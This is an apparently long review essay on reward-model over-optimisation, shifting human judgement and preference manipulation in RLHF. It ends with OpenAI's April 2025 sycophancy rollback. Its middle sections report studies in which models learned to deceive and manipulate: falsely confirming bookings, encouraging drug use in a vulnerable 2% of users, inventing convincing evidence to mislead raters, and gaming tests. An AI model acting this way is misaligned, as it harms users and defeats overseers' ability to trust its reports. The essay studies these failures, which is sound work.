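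Larger reward models led to higher gold scores. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, yet its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that the result for the KL penalty may depend on their training settings.

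They also considered a simple explanation, that the learned score is the gold score plus independent noise. If the gold score has variance $\tau^2$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, each extra point of learned score comes with $\tau^2/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$ extra points of gold score on average. The supplier in Lucas's model used the same formula to interpret prices. Independent noise can explain why quality rises more slowly than the score, but not why quality eventually falls, because the fraction is always positive. The reward model's errors must be larger or more systematic in the outputs that training favours.

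*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these curves to methods that train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4. A fixed set of comparisons can therefore be enough to cause over-optimisation, even without a separate frozen reward model.

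Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for the effect of more comparisons. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) gave a rule that includes the amount of preference data. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model meant to keep up with the policy as it changes. Its inputs include the policy's hidden states, the internal values a language model computes while processing text. These states change during training even when the request and answer stay the same. Like the earlier Model B, this reward model therefore uses information about the current policy. But hidden states describe the policy, whereas a rater's trust in the policy depends on what the rater has noticed about it.

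### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues argue that standard RLHF can miss the best policy even with unlimited data. Suppose readers like confidence up to a point, so that a draft with confidence $c$ is worth $4c - c^2$, which is highest at $c=2$. Suppose also that the reward model can represent only a straight line. If the old drafts are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the best-fitting line has a slope of $+2$, and more old drafts would only make that estimate more precise. A policy trained on this reward model keeps adding confidence beyond 2, even though a line fitted to drafts between 2 and 4 would slope downwards.

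Ackermann and colleagues correct for this by weighting the old comparisons, as described earlier. If $\pi_1$ is the policy that wrote the answers and $\pi_i$ is the current one, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}.$$

For example, if the current policy is three times as likely as the old one to write one draft and twice as likely to write the other, the pair gets a weight of 6. If it is half as likely to write each, the weight is 1/4. In the straight-line example, if the current policy mostly writes drafts near $c=2$, old drafts near 2 would get most of the weight. The fitted line would be almost flat there, so training would stop increasing confidence.

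The error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons, so a largest weight of 10 requires about 100 times as much data as a largest weight of 1 for the same guarantee.

Refitting the reward model after every policy update would take too much computation, so Ackermann and colleagues refitted it after every 100,000 training samples. At each refit, they also reset the KL penalty so that it measured distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chatbot requests, using an 8-billion-parameter gold model. The table gives the share of outputs that the gold model preferred to a reference answer.

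| Task and starting model | Standard RLHF | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The method beat standard RLHF in every row, but only the first row is an average of several runs. The 28-point gain for Pythia 2.8B is partly due to a weak baseline, since a method without a reward model reached 64.8% there. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, the method still raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%.

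It is less clear that the reweighting caused these gains. To keep the estimates stable, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power of 0.001 in their main language-model experiments. This turns a weight of one million into 1.014, so most comparisons counted almost equally.

A separate test on summaries kept the original reward model and changed only the reference point for the KL penalty. This raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full three-stage method reached 71.7%. About two-thirds of the gain came without any reweighting. Each figure comes from a single run, and other runs with different flattening settings varied by more than four points without a clear pattern. The theory shows how output shift can mislead training, but these experiments give weaker support for reweighting as a fix.

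The weight formula also shows what a company would need if requests and judgements had changed too. The full weight would be

$$w \cdot \frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)} \cdot \frac{P_{\text{new}}(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)}{P_{\text{old}}(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)}.$$

The company could estimate the ratio for requests from its logs, without new labels, but it would have to ask people again to estimate the ratio for judgements. In the earlier example, the chance that a rater chose the confident draft fell from 57% to 43%. Old verdicts in favour of the confident draft should then get a weight of about 0.75, and old verdicts against it about 1.33.

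### Retraining over several rounds

Developers can instead collect new comparisons from each new policy. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated this cycle four times using AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions for testing chatbot training. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the answers, and they trained a new reward model on the labels. The policies had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. Most configurations ran with eight random seeds.

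Over-optimisation fell from round to round. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergences when each round's policy started from the original model. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. At high divergences, the distributions of learned and gold scores also moved apart again in every round, with some errors that were not visible in the average scores.

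Wolf and colleagues trained the reward model on only the latest comparisons, on a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or on everything collected so far. Using everything worked best. Training on only the latest comparisons still beat the first round, which had the same amount of data, so fresh outputs helped even without more data. The further gain from keeping everything may come largely from having more data, since the reward model in the fourth round then had four times as many comparisons.

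Keeping old data is safe here because the gold model would label it the same way today. It could be unsafe with human raters, whose preferences can change. Suppose raters chose a confident draft over a shorter one 57% of the time in the first three rounds and 43% in the fourth. Pooling equal numbers of comparisons from each round gives 53.5%, so the reward model would still favour the confident draft after raters had come to prefer the shorter one.

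The results also depended on where each new policy started. Restarting from the original model every round was the most reliable choice, although it discards what the previous policy learned. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in round two, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in rounds three or four. Their outputs had become less varied, which left training with fewer alternatives to reinforce. Starting from a mixture of the previous policy's final and initial weights gave steady improvement on average, but runs that had over-optimised badly did not recover.

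A better reward model therefore may not repair a policy that an earlier reward model damaged. A company that retrains its reward model should also consider going back to an older version of the policy. This problem arose even though the gold model's standard never changed and its labels contained no human error.

### Where to collect new labels

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* gives a theoretical account of what new labels can fix. It limits the gap between a policy's measured performance and its true value by the sum of three errors:

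- **Sampling error** comes from testing the policy on a limited number of requests and answers.
- **Reward-shift error** comes from using the reward model on requests and answers unlike its training data.
- **Clipping error** comes from capping extreme values in the KL penalty, which developers do to keep training stable.

Testing on more requests reduces only the sampling error. The reward-shift error is at most $C\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution and

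$$C = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\left[\left(\frac{D_{\text{now}}(x,y)}{D_{\text{train}}(x,y)}\right)^2\right]}.$$

$D_{\text{train}}$ is the distribution of requests and answers in the reward model's training data, and $D_{\text{now}}$ is the distribution of requests the current policy receives and answers it produces. If the two are identical, $C$ is 1. $C$ grows as the policy more often produces answers that were rare in training. $C$ is at most the product of one factor for requests and one for answers, so the bound separates input shift from output shift.

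Suppose legal letters made up 10% of the writing assistant's labelled requests and now make up half of all requests. The factor for requests is then

$$\sqrt{0.1\left(\frac{0.5}{0.1}\right)^2 + 0.9\left(\frac{0.5}{0.9}\right)^2} \approx 1.67.$$

If the share of confident drafts has also risen from 20% to 80% for every kind of request, the factor for answers is about 1.80, which makes $C$ about 3. On a scale from 0 to 1, a reward model with a typical error of 0.1 on its old data could then be off by up to 0.3 in its estimate of the policy's average quality.

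More labels on the old kinds of request and draft can reduce $L$ but leave $C$ at 3. Labels on current drafts for current requests reduce $C$. If they make up a share $s$ of the training data, $C$ cannot exceed $1/\sqrt{s}$, because no pair of request and answer can then be more than $1/s$ times as common now as in training. The limit is about 1.4 if half the data is current, but about 3.2 if only a tenth is, which is no improvement on 3. The company can therefore keep many of its old comparisons, as long as people would still judge them the same way.

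The paper doesn't derive how many labels to collect, and its bound is too loose to determine that number for long texts. If each of 200 words independently contributed a factor of 1.05 to the average inside the square root, $C$ would be about 130, and the bound would allow an error far larger than the reward scale. Pairwise labels also don't measure $L$ directly. The bound is more useful for deciding which labels to collect than for predicting the size of the error.

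It also assumes that the true reward never changes. If readers' standard changed from $r_{\text{old}}$ to $r_{\text{new}}$, the limit would need an extra term for the average size of $r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}$ on current outputs. Only labels from current readers can reduce that term.

### Reward models meant to rest on causes

Another approach is to make the reward model ignore features that merely accompany good answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested this on length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The researchers had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. A preference between the original and the rewrite shows that feature's effect more directly than a correlation in ordinary data.

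On average, the features correlated at $+0.36$ with the reward models' preferences and $-0.12$ with people's. The training data partly explain the difference. When only one of two answers used a list, the original raters had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time.

To correct the models, the researchers added training pairs in which a good answer beat a worse one rewritten to contain the unwanted feature. This lowered the models' average disagreement with human majorities from 39.4% to 32.5%, without a noticeable loss on a general benchmark. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 points for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The original models had not favoured lists or flattery more than people did, so the added pairs overcorrected.

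*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model, CausalRM, that doesn't require the unwanted features to be named in advance. CausalRM splits its internal representation of an answer into a "causal" and a "non-causal" part, and only the causal part determines the score. A second predictor estimates raters' preferences from the non-causal part, and training changes the representation to make those estimates fail. A penalty also limits how much information the causal part can carry.

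CausalRM averaged 85.6% accuracy on unfamiliar mathematics datasets, compared with 83.0% for a standard reward model, and 62.3% on unfamiliar dialogue datasets, compared with 59.7%. Policies trained with CausalRM answered 89.6% of unfamiliar mathematics problems correctly, compared with 83.1% for policies trained with the standard model and 88.5% for those trained with the best alternative.

Yang and colleagues also planted a misleading signal by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both. Average accuracy on the familiar dialogue data fell by 11.4 points for the standard model but only 1.7 for CausalRM.

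That is good evidence of robustness to this phrase, but nothing in the training objective identifies the phrase as non-causal. The phrase predicted preferences in the training data, so a model could have lowered its prediction error by keeping it in the causal part. The limit on information may have discouraged this. A real cause and a reliable correlate can fit data from one setting equally well, as Sargent's two theories of money can.

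A feature can also have a real effect on raters without being policy-invariant. In the writing-assistant example, a confident tone does cause higher ratings, but a perfect experiment under the first policy would measure a weight of 0.8, which is wrong under the later, noisier policy. Discarding tone would also be wrong, since it carries some information under both policies.

The weight people gave to features also varied between datasets in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. List formatting correlated much more strongly with human preference in the rewritten pairs than in the original training data, while jargon correlated less strongly. The researchers suggest that isolating a feature made it easier to notice. The two datasets used different raters and answers, so these differences don't prove that anyone's judgement changed, but they are a reason not to treat a weight measured in one setting as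 permanent.

Tests on tone, length or flattery have so far shown robustness to new datasets and planted signals. To show invariance, researchers would have to give people experience with a different policy and then measure again how the same feature affects their choices.

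## Experiments in which people or simulated users respond

Measuring people's choices again after they have used a different policy can show that their judgement has changed, but not whether a reward model should match the old judgement or the new one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is hard to decide because a policy that can change what people want can earn approval that way instead of by improving its outputs.

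### A reward function that the policy can change

A Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an agent acting over time, has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues define a dynamic reward MDP, which has a reward function for each state of mind the person might be in:

$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \{R_\theta\} \rangle.$$

The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the states of the outside world, $\mathcal{A}$ the available actions, and $\Theta$ the person's possible cognitive states. A cognitive state $\theta$ describes the person, not the model, and covers anything that affects how they evaluate an action, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition function $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each next state of the world and the person, so an action can change both. In performative reinforcement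 learning, rewards can also change in response to the policy, but the method scores a policy by the rewards after they have changed. Carroll and colleagues leave open whose evaluation should count.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Bob's evaluation of each action depends on which state he is in:

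| Bob's state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system acts three times, and Bob scores each action according to his state at that moment. Doing nothing gets 30 points. Showing conspiracy theories gets −100 the first time and 100 each time after that, for a total of 100. The highest-scoring policy is therefore to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he would have given the whole sequence −300 at the start.

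Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible cognitive states and cannot return to the first after leaving it. If a policy can earn a higher long-run average reward in the second state than any policy can in the first, a system that plans far enough ahead will move the person into the second. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have this incentive, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

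Planning less far ahead removes some of these incentives but creates others. For example, a recommender that considers only the next click may choose clickbait, which raises engagement immediately but makes users distrust its later recommendations.

### Earlier, current, later or informed judgements

Scoring each action by the person's current judgement is the rule that favours converting Bob. It seems natural because the person judging the action is the one who experiences it, but it assumes that a point of approval from Bob is worth the same in either state, which philosophers dispute.

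A company could instead keep using Bob's earlier judgements, much as a frozen reward model does. The system would leave him alone if it had learned his preferences before his conversion. If it had learned them afterwards, it would keep him a conspiracy theorist and reconvert him if he changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the reward model might not help, because the converted Bob would ask for more of the same.

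Acting on a person's earlier judgements can also lead to changes they come to regret. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would dislike being one. A system that follows his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he then scores every step at −10.

Later judgements benefit from hindsight, but relying on them gives the system even more incentive to influence people. If only Bob's final opinion counts, converting him is best even when the system acts just once, because he then values the action at 100 instead of 10. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to this case because raters judge an answer after reading it. Flattery, an authoritative tone or withheld information can therefore increase the approval that training rewards.

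That leaves informed judgements, meaning what people would want if they knew the facts and could think clearly. Nobody can put raters in that condition, and no known method reliably recovers such preferences from ordinary, biased feedback. Deciding which state of mind counts as informed also requires a value judgement.

Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her, but is glad of the nudges once she has started exercising. Her payoffs are identical to Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and Bob's system to leave him alone, but any rule that uses only the payoffs must treat the two cases alike.

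A cautious alternative is to accept a policy only if every version of the person likes it at least as much as doing nothing. For Bob, this rules out every policy except doing nothing. It might be less restrictive for the writing assistant. The company could ask both new and experienced readers to compare each proposed policy with the old one. Both groups would probably approve of fewer factual errors, while extra confidence might appeal only to new readers.

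The choice is also easier when only beliefs have changed. Readers who have learned from experience to distrust a confident tone are better informed than before, but if they have just grown tired of it, neither their old judgement nor their new one is more accurate.

### Training on simulated users' approval

Much of the early experimental work on these incentives concerned recommender systems. Carroll and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which a system learned simulated users' preferences and how those preferences changed. The study evaluated recommendations by the preferences users would have developed without the system. This avoids rewarding a conversion like Bob's, but it also doesn't reward helping people develop better preferences. Such simulations can show that a system would gain by shifting preferences, but they don't measure how much real recommenders have shifted them.

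Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested chatbots in a similar way. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, other language models rated its answers, and the researchers trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. They then repeated the process with the updated model. The simulations covered four situations:

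- **Therapy:** users wanted support for harmful behaviour, such as drug use, and approved of answers that encouraged it.
- **Booking:** the booking tool failed, but users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it.
- **Advice:** users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and rated later answers higher if they tried it and enjoyed it.
- **Politics:** users preferred answers that agreed with their opinions.

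Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use, falsely report successful bookings, leave out the risks of harmful actions and agree with extreme political views. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made most users reward good advice. Even when only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and give them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Average ratings can therefore hide serious harm to a small group. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also showed no difference between this model and the original.

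Adding safety examples had little effect on the therapy model, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations from training worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the model trained with this filter stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling.

Every round used fresh ratings of the latest model's answers, which is the usual remedy for output shift. Fresh ratings could not help here because these users rewarded the harmful answers.

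Users rated answers in the same way from round to round, so most of the experiment concerned output shift. The advice setting came closest to a dynamic reward process, because the chatbot could influence an action that changed the user's later ratings. But the researchers wrote the enjoyable outcome into the simulation, and they acknowledge that this setup was unrealistic.

### Raters who make more mistakes

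Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people evaluate language models on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a given problem. The researchers trained one question-answering model with a reward model built for that task, and another with a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models. For programming, the reward depended on whether the program passed two easy tests.

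The evaluators were 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. RLHF raised their approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models' true accuracy barely improved. The evaluators also made more mistakes:

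| Task and reward | All verdicts wrong, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained programming model's code and wrote slightly more tests for it, so they had not become careless. But the trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests despite being wrong.

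A rater's error rate can rise in this way even if the rater doesn't change. Suppose a rater approves 10% of drafts with obvious mistakes and 60% of drafts with subtle ones. If four-fifths of the faulty drafts contain obvious mistakes and the rest contain subtle ones, the rater approves 20% of all faulty drafts. If training reverses those proportions, the rater approves 50%. The rater would still judge each of the old drafts the same way, so this is output shift rather than judgement shift.

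Wen and colleagues presented their training as standard RLHF, but other researchers who examined the code disputed this. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the model received only the first 482 during training, so it lacked the information to answer most of the questions. The reward models received none of the story, so they could reward an argument only for how convincing it sounded.

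These researchers reran the question-answering experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full story. They also used a newer language model and asked it to explain its reasoning before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased, whereas in the original set-up it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the stories again in the new set-up, accuracy was considerably lower, but it did not fall as the reward rose during training. The shortened stories therefore explain much of the original result, but probably not all of it.

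Wen replied that the set-up was realistic because developers often shorten long texts to save computation, and human raters rarely have time to check a long document. The rerun did not include human evaluators or repeat the programming experiment, in which about 30% of the problem descriptions had also been cut short. Wen and colleagues' study is therefore still good evidence that a policy can make raters less accurate, but weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such a policy.

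### People who learn an AI's bias

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested whether contact with an AI changes people's judgement. Fifty participants saw groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and judged whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

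The classifier exaggerated the bias because the labels were noisy. If a classifier can learn nothing from the faces and 53% of its training labels are "more sad", it is most accurate when it always gives that answer. The classifier did this when Glickman and Sharot trained it on random labels with a 3-point bias. When the labels had the same bias but were almost all correct, it did not amplify the bias.

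Another 50 people then judged 300 groups of faces, seeing the AI classifier's answer after giving their own. Before working with the AI, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. The share was 50.7% in the first of six blocks with the AI and 61.4% in the last. They were not simply copying the AI, because they answered for each group before seeing its answer. Among people who saw other humans' answers instead of the AI's, the share did not change significantly.

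Part of the effect came from participants' belief that the answers were an AI's. When the researchers told participants that the classifier was another person, the share of "more sad" answers reached only 55.3% in the last block. Human answers labelled as an AI's raised the share to 54.6%.

In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 percentage points raised participants' own average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points. An accurate algorithm improved their estimates, so adapting to an AI can also make evaluators more accurate.

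The researchers also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the pictures showed white men. After seeing some of these pictures, participants chose a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns showed no such rise.

This is judgement shift, because people gave different answers to the same kind of question after contact with the AI. The face and dot tasks had correct answers, so the change was in accuracy rather than taste. If a company collected new labels from these participants, the labels would agree with the biased AI more often than before, and the company might mistake that for an improvement. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the changes lasted.

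### The same people after weeks of use

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) tested over a month whether people's opinion of an AI's style changes as they get used to it. The researchers compared chatbots that tried to build a relationship with the user and chatbots that avoided doing so, setting the strength of this behaviour by adjusting the model's internal activity. On average, people found the relationship-seeking chatbots more engaging and likeable. But ratings of how engaging these chatbots were fell by 0.17 percentage points per session, while the same ratings for the relationship-avoiding chatbots rose by 0.19.

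At those rates, 20 sessions would narrow the gap by about 7 points. Participants' ratings of the chatbots' usefulness stayed consistent, so the change was specific to enjoyment. Raters who try a chatbot briefly would therefore overestimate how much regular users will enjoy this style. A reward model trained on their choices would have the same error, even if it predicted those choices perfectly.

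*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which 118 people had seven conversations over three weeks with an older chatbot called Mitsuku. They too liked the chatbot less as time went on, and they told it less about themselves.

*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, who found that sycophantic answers increased people's trust in an AI and their preference for it. But the same answers also made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts with others.

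In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers randomly assigned each participant a chatbot, without revealing whether it was sycophantic, and followed them through 12 sessions over three weeks. Those with a sycophantic chatbot came to find talking to other people harder and less rewarding. Answers to a question about preferring AI to people can't be directly compared before and after, because it referred to chatbots in general at the start but to the participant's own chatbot in the weekly surveys.

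Such changes can also affect what people choose to discuss with an assistant. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. The analysis covered 944 people in two experiments, one using GPT-4o and the other Claude Opus 4.6. People rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had said they preferred the AI. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, whatever their initial preference.

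Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI in which 981 people had daily conversations with an AI. Their preferences shifted towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal, so the passage of time alone is unlikely to explain the shift. If people act on such preferences, the assistant will receive more personal requests, an input shift caused by its own earlier answers. The experiments also suggest a problem with relying on users' ratings, since people who have chosen an assistant may rate it more favourably than those who use it only because nobody else is available.

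*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) tested directly for judgement shift by having scientists rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds. The study repeated 63 different ideas, showing each scientist one they had already rated. The ratings drifted, but the researchers could not rule out that scientists judged an idea differently because they recognised it. Repeating several ideas per scientist would also have made it easier to separate real change from ordinary inconsistency.

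### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Chatbot Arena provides a much longer record, although it is not an experiment with assigned treatments. Visitors write a request, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed.

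For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an overall average of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs appeared often in both years, and the share rose for every one of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. It also rose by 2.30 points a month when the same voter judged the same pair of models. (The data identify voters by network address, which may not always correspond to one person.)

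The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change in 2024. Chen and colleagues explain this with a threshold $r$ for an acceptable answer. If the answers have qualities $q_a$ and $q_b$, the voter rejects both when

$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r.$$

Suppose two answers have qualities of 5 and 6. If the voter's threshold for an acceptable answer rises from 5.5 to 6.5, the verdict changes from a win for the better answer to "both are bad", although the voter still thinks the same answer is better. The verdict could also change because the voter notices more flaws, so the data do not show whether people's standards rose or their checking improved.

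Pairwise training is therefore partly protected from this kind of judgement shift, unlike training on approval or disapproval of single answers, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores. Even if the ranking stays stable, voters may value different features than before, because changes in how much they care about tone and accuracy could cancel out.

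Voters wrote new requests each time, so the votes do not compare identical answers. Chen and colleagues found the same rise after accounting for the language, content and difficulty of requests, so a change in the requests is an unlikely explanation. They attribute the trend to progress across all AI models. For a company with one assistant, most of this drift would come from other companies' models and would continue even if the company never released another version.

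The trend was similar across models, so votes on other models may help correct for it. When Chen and colleagues used those votes to estimate each month's change and subtracted it, the average rise fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A company could do the same by regularly asking users to judge a few old models alongside its current one.

### Mistakes and changed standards

A company should respond differently when raters make more mistakes than when they want different things. More time, better tools or expert checks can reduce mistakes. If raters' standards have changed, the company needs new labels and has to decide whose judgement to follow. The experiments provide different kinds of evidence about these changes:

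| Study | Main shift | What changed in the evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Output | Nothing; the rules for giving feedback stayed fixed |
| Wen and colleagues | Output | More mistakes on the new outputs; no test for changed standards |
| Glickman and Sharot | Judgement | Accuracy, and beliefs about who does a job |
| *Neural steering vectors* | Judgement | Enjoyment of a style, but not views of its usefulness |
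| Chen and colleagues | Judgement | Stricter standards or closer checking |
| Shi and colleagues | Input, if people act on their new preferences | Preferred source of emotional support |

The month-long chatbot study comes closest to the situation after a release, because people's ratings changed in response to a particular style of AI. None of the studies trained a reward model on people's judgements, released a policy trained with that model, and then asked the same people to judge the original pairs again. Repeating the judgements would measure how much of the reward model's data the policy had made obsolete.

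### How far simulated users can stand in for people

Simulated users allow experiments that would be expensive or unethical with real ones, such as repeatedly deploying a chatbot that might encourage drug use and observing whether vulnerable people reward it. Williams and colleagues argue that their simulations need to be realistic for only a small minority, since the model learned to target a group as small as 2% of users. This is a reasonable argument that the danger exists, but it doesn't establish how often such users appear or how easily a model could recognise them in practice.

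Williams and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to simulate users in three of the settings, but found it too unrealistic for the advice setting and used GPT-4o-mini there instead. Paid raters also differ from real users. A model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share.

The largest gap between simulated users and people is in how they learn over time. A simulated traveller who believes a false booking confirmation never arrives at the airport without a ticket, so never learns to distrust the chatbot. Researchers could add a rule for losing trust, but the results would then depend on that rule. Like the simulated households trained on snapshots of decisions, a simulated user may match people's current ratings but fail to predict how people will adjust.

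Researchers could test simulated users by giving them the same month of conversations that real participants had. A useful simulation would match the first session's ratings and also reproduce the gradual loss of interest in relationship-seeking chatbots, the growing appeal of other chatbots and the steady ratings of usefulness.

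## What has been seen in deployed systems

Users of deployed assistants rate answers every day, so companies can observe people's reactions without simulating them, but little of this evidence is public. The best-documented case is a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew within days. Other evidence comes from an older prediction system and from institutions that judge human work.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

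On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI gives its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

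Changes that are harmless on their own can cause harm together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an honest answer beats a flattering one by 4 points on the primary signal but loses by 3 points on the thumbs signal. If the two signals count equally, the honest answer leads by half a point on average. Suppose memory then makes the flattery more personal and raises its lead on the thumbs signal to 5 points. The flattering answer now wins by half a point. Without the thumbs signal, the honest answer would still have won after the change to memory.

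This was output shift, since the model could become sycophantic without anyone's judgement changing. Old labels were not the main problem, because the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data came from current users. Recent feedback gave no protection because some users rewarded the wrong behaviour, as in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

OpenAI did not catch the problem before the release. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on stored test cases, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

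The A/B test could show that the update raised approval, but not that it improved the answers. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which had just become part of the training signal. A policy that has learned to exploit a measure in its training signal is likely to pass a test that uses the same measure.

After the full release, OpenAI concluded from a single weekend of monitoring that something was wrong. The small test may have missed harms that were rare but obvious among the 500 million people who, by OpenAI's count, used ChatGPT each week. Public criticism may also have made users notice flattery they had previously enjoyed, which would be judgement shift. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes OpenAI's first explanation, which was that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change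 over time. OpenAI published no ratings from before and after the release that would separate these possibilities.

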